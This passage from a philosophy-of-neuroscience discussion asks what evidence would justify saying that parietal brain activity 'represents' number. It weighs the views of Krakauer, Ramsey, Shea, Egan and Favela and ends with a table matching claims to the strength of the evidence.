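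Krakauer and Ramsey would want evidence of consumption, and to get it researchers would have to change the neural activity. Suppose stimulation made 10 dots produce the activity that 12 normally produce. Someone comparing them with a second display of 11 should then say that the first had more. If the task was instead to pick the display with fewer dots, the same stimulation should make the person pick the second. If the task was to add 5, the answer should be 17. A relay with a fixed connection to one button couldn't produce all three results. Magnetic pulses through the skull are probably too imprecise to shift an estimate so precisely, so the experiment might need monkeys with electrodes, and simpler tasks than addition.

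A realist like Shea would be especially interested in mistakes, such as when someone sees 10 dots and reports 12. If the parietal activity looks as it usually does for 12, the error was probably already present there, and if it looks as it usually does for 10, a later process probably went wrong. People rarely confuse 6, 10 and 17, the numbers in the original displays, so the numbers would have to be closer together. The researchers would also have to measure the activity before the person decides, to rule out feedback from the decision, and this is difficult because brain scans are slow.

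Egan wouldn't require any of these experiments before the authors could use the word "represents". She would probably let them write "represents number" in the introduction, to remind readers why the study matters, but ask them to state their findings in causal terms and not to suggest that they have explained how a brain state can be about a number. Favela would have them avoid "represents" throughout.

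Most of these demands concern how much a conclusion claims, and it is possible to match the wording to the evidence.

| What researchers have shown | What they can write |
|---|---|
| A decoder tells the numbers apart | "Parietal activity carries information about displays with different numbers of dots" |
| Number still explains the activity after they allow for contrast and the other properties | "The activity depends on number, over and above the properties we tested" |
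| Changing the activity changes people's judgments | "The activity helps to cause judgments of number" |
| One change shifts comparisons and sums as a single wrong number would | "The brain uses the activity to stand in for number" |

The first three sentences don't need the word "represents", which would add no information about the experiment. Ramsey might well accept the word in the fourth. Egan and Shea would still disagree about whether that sentence describes a property of the brain or summarises its causes and effects, but they could run the same experiments and expect the same results.
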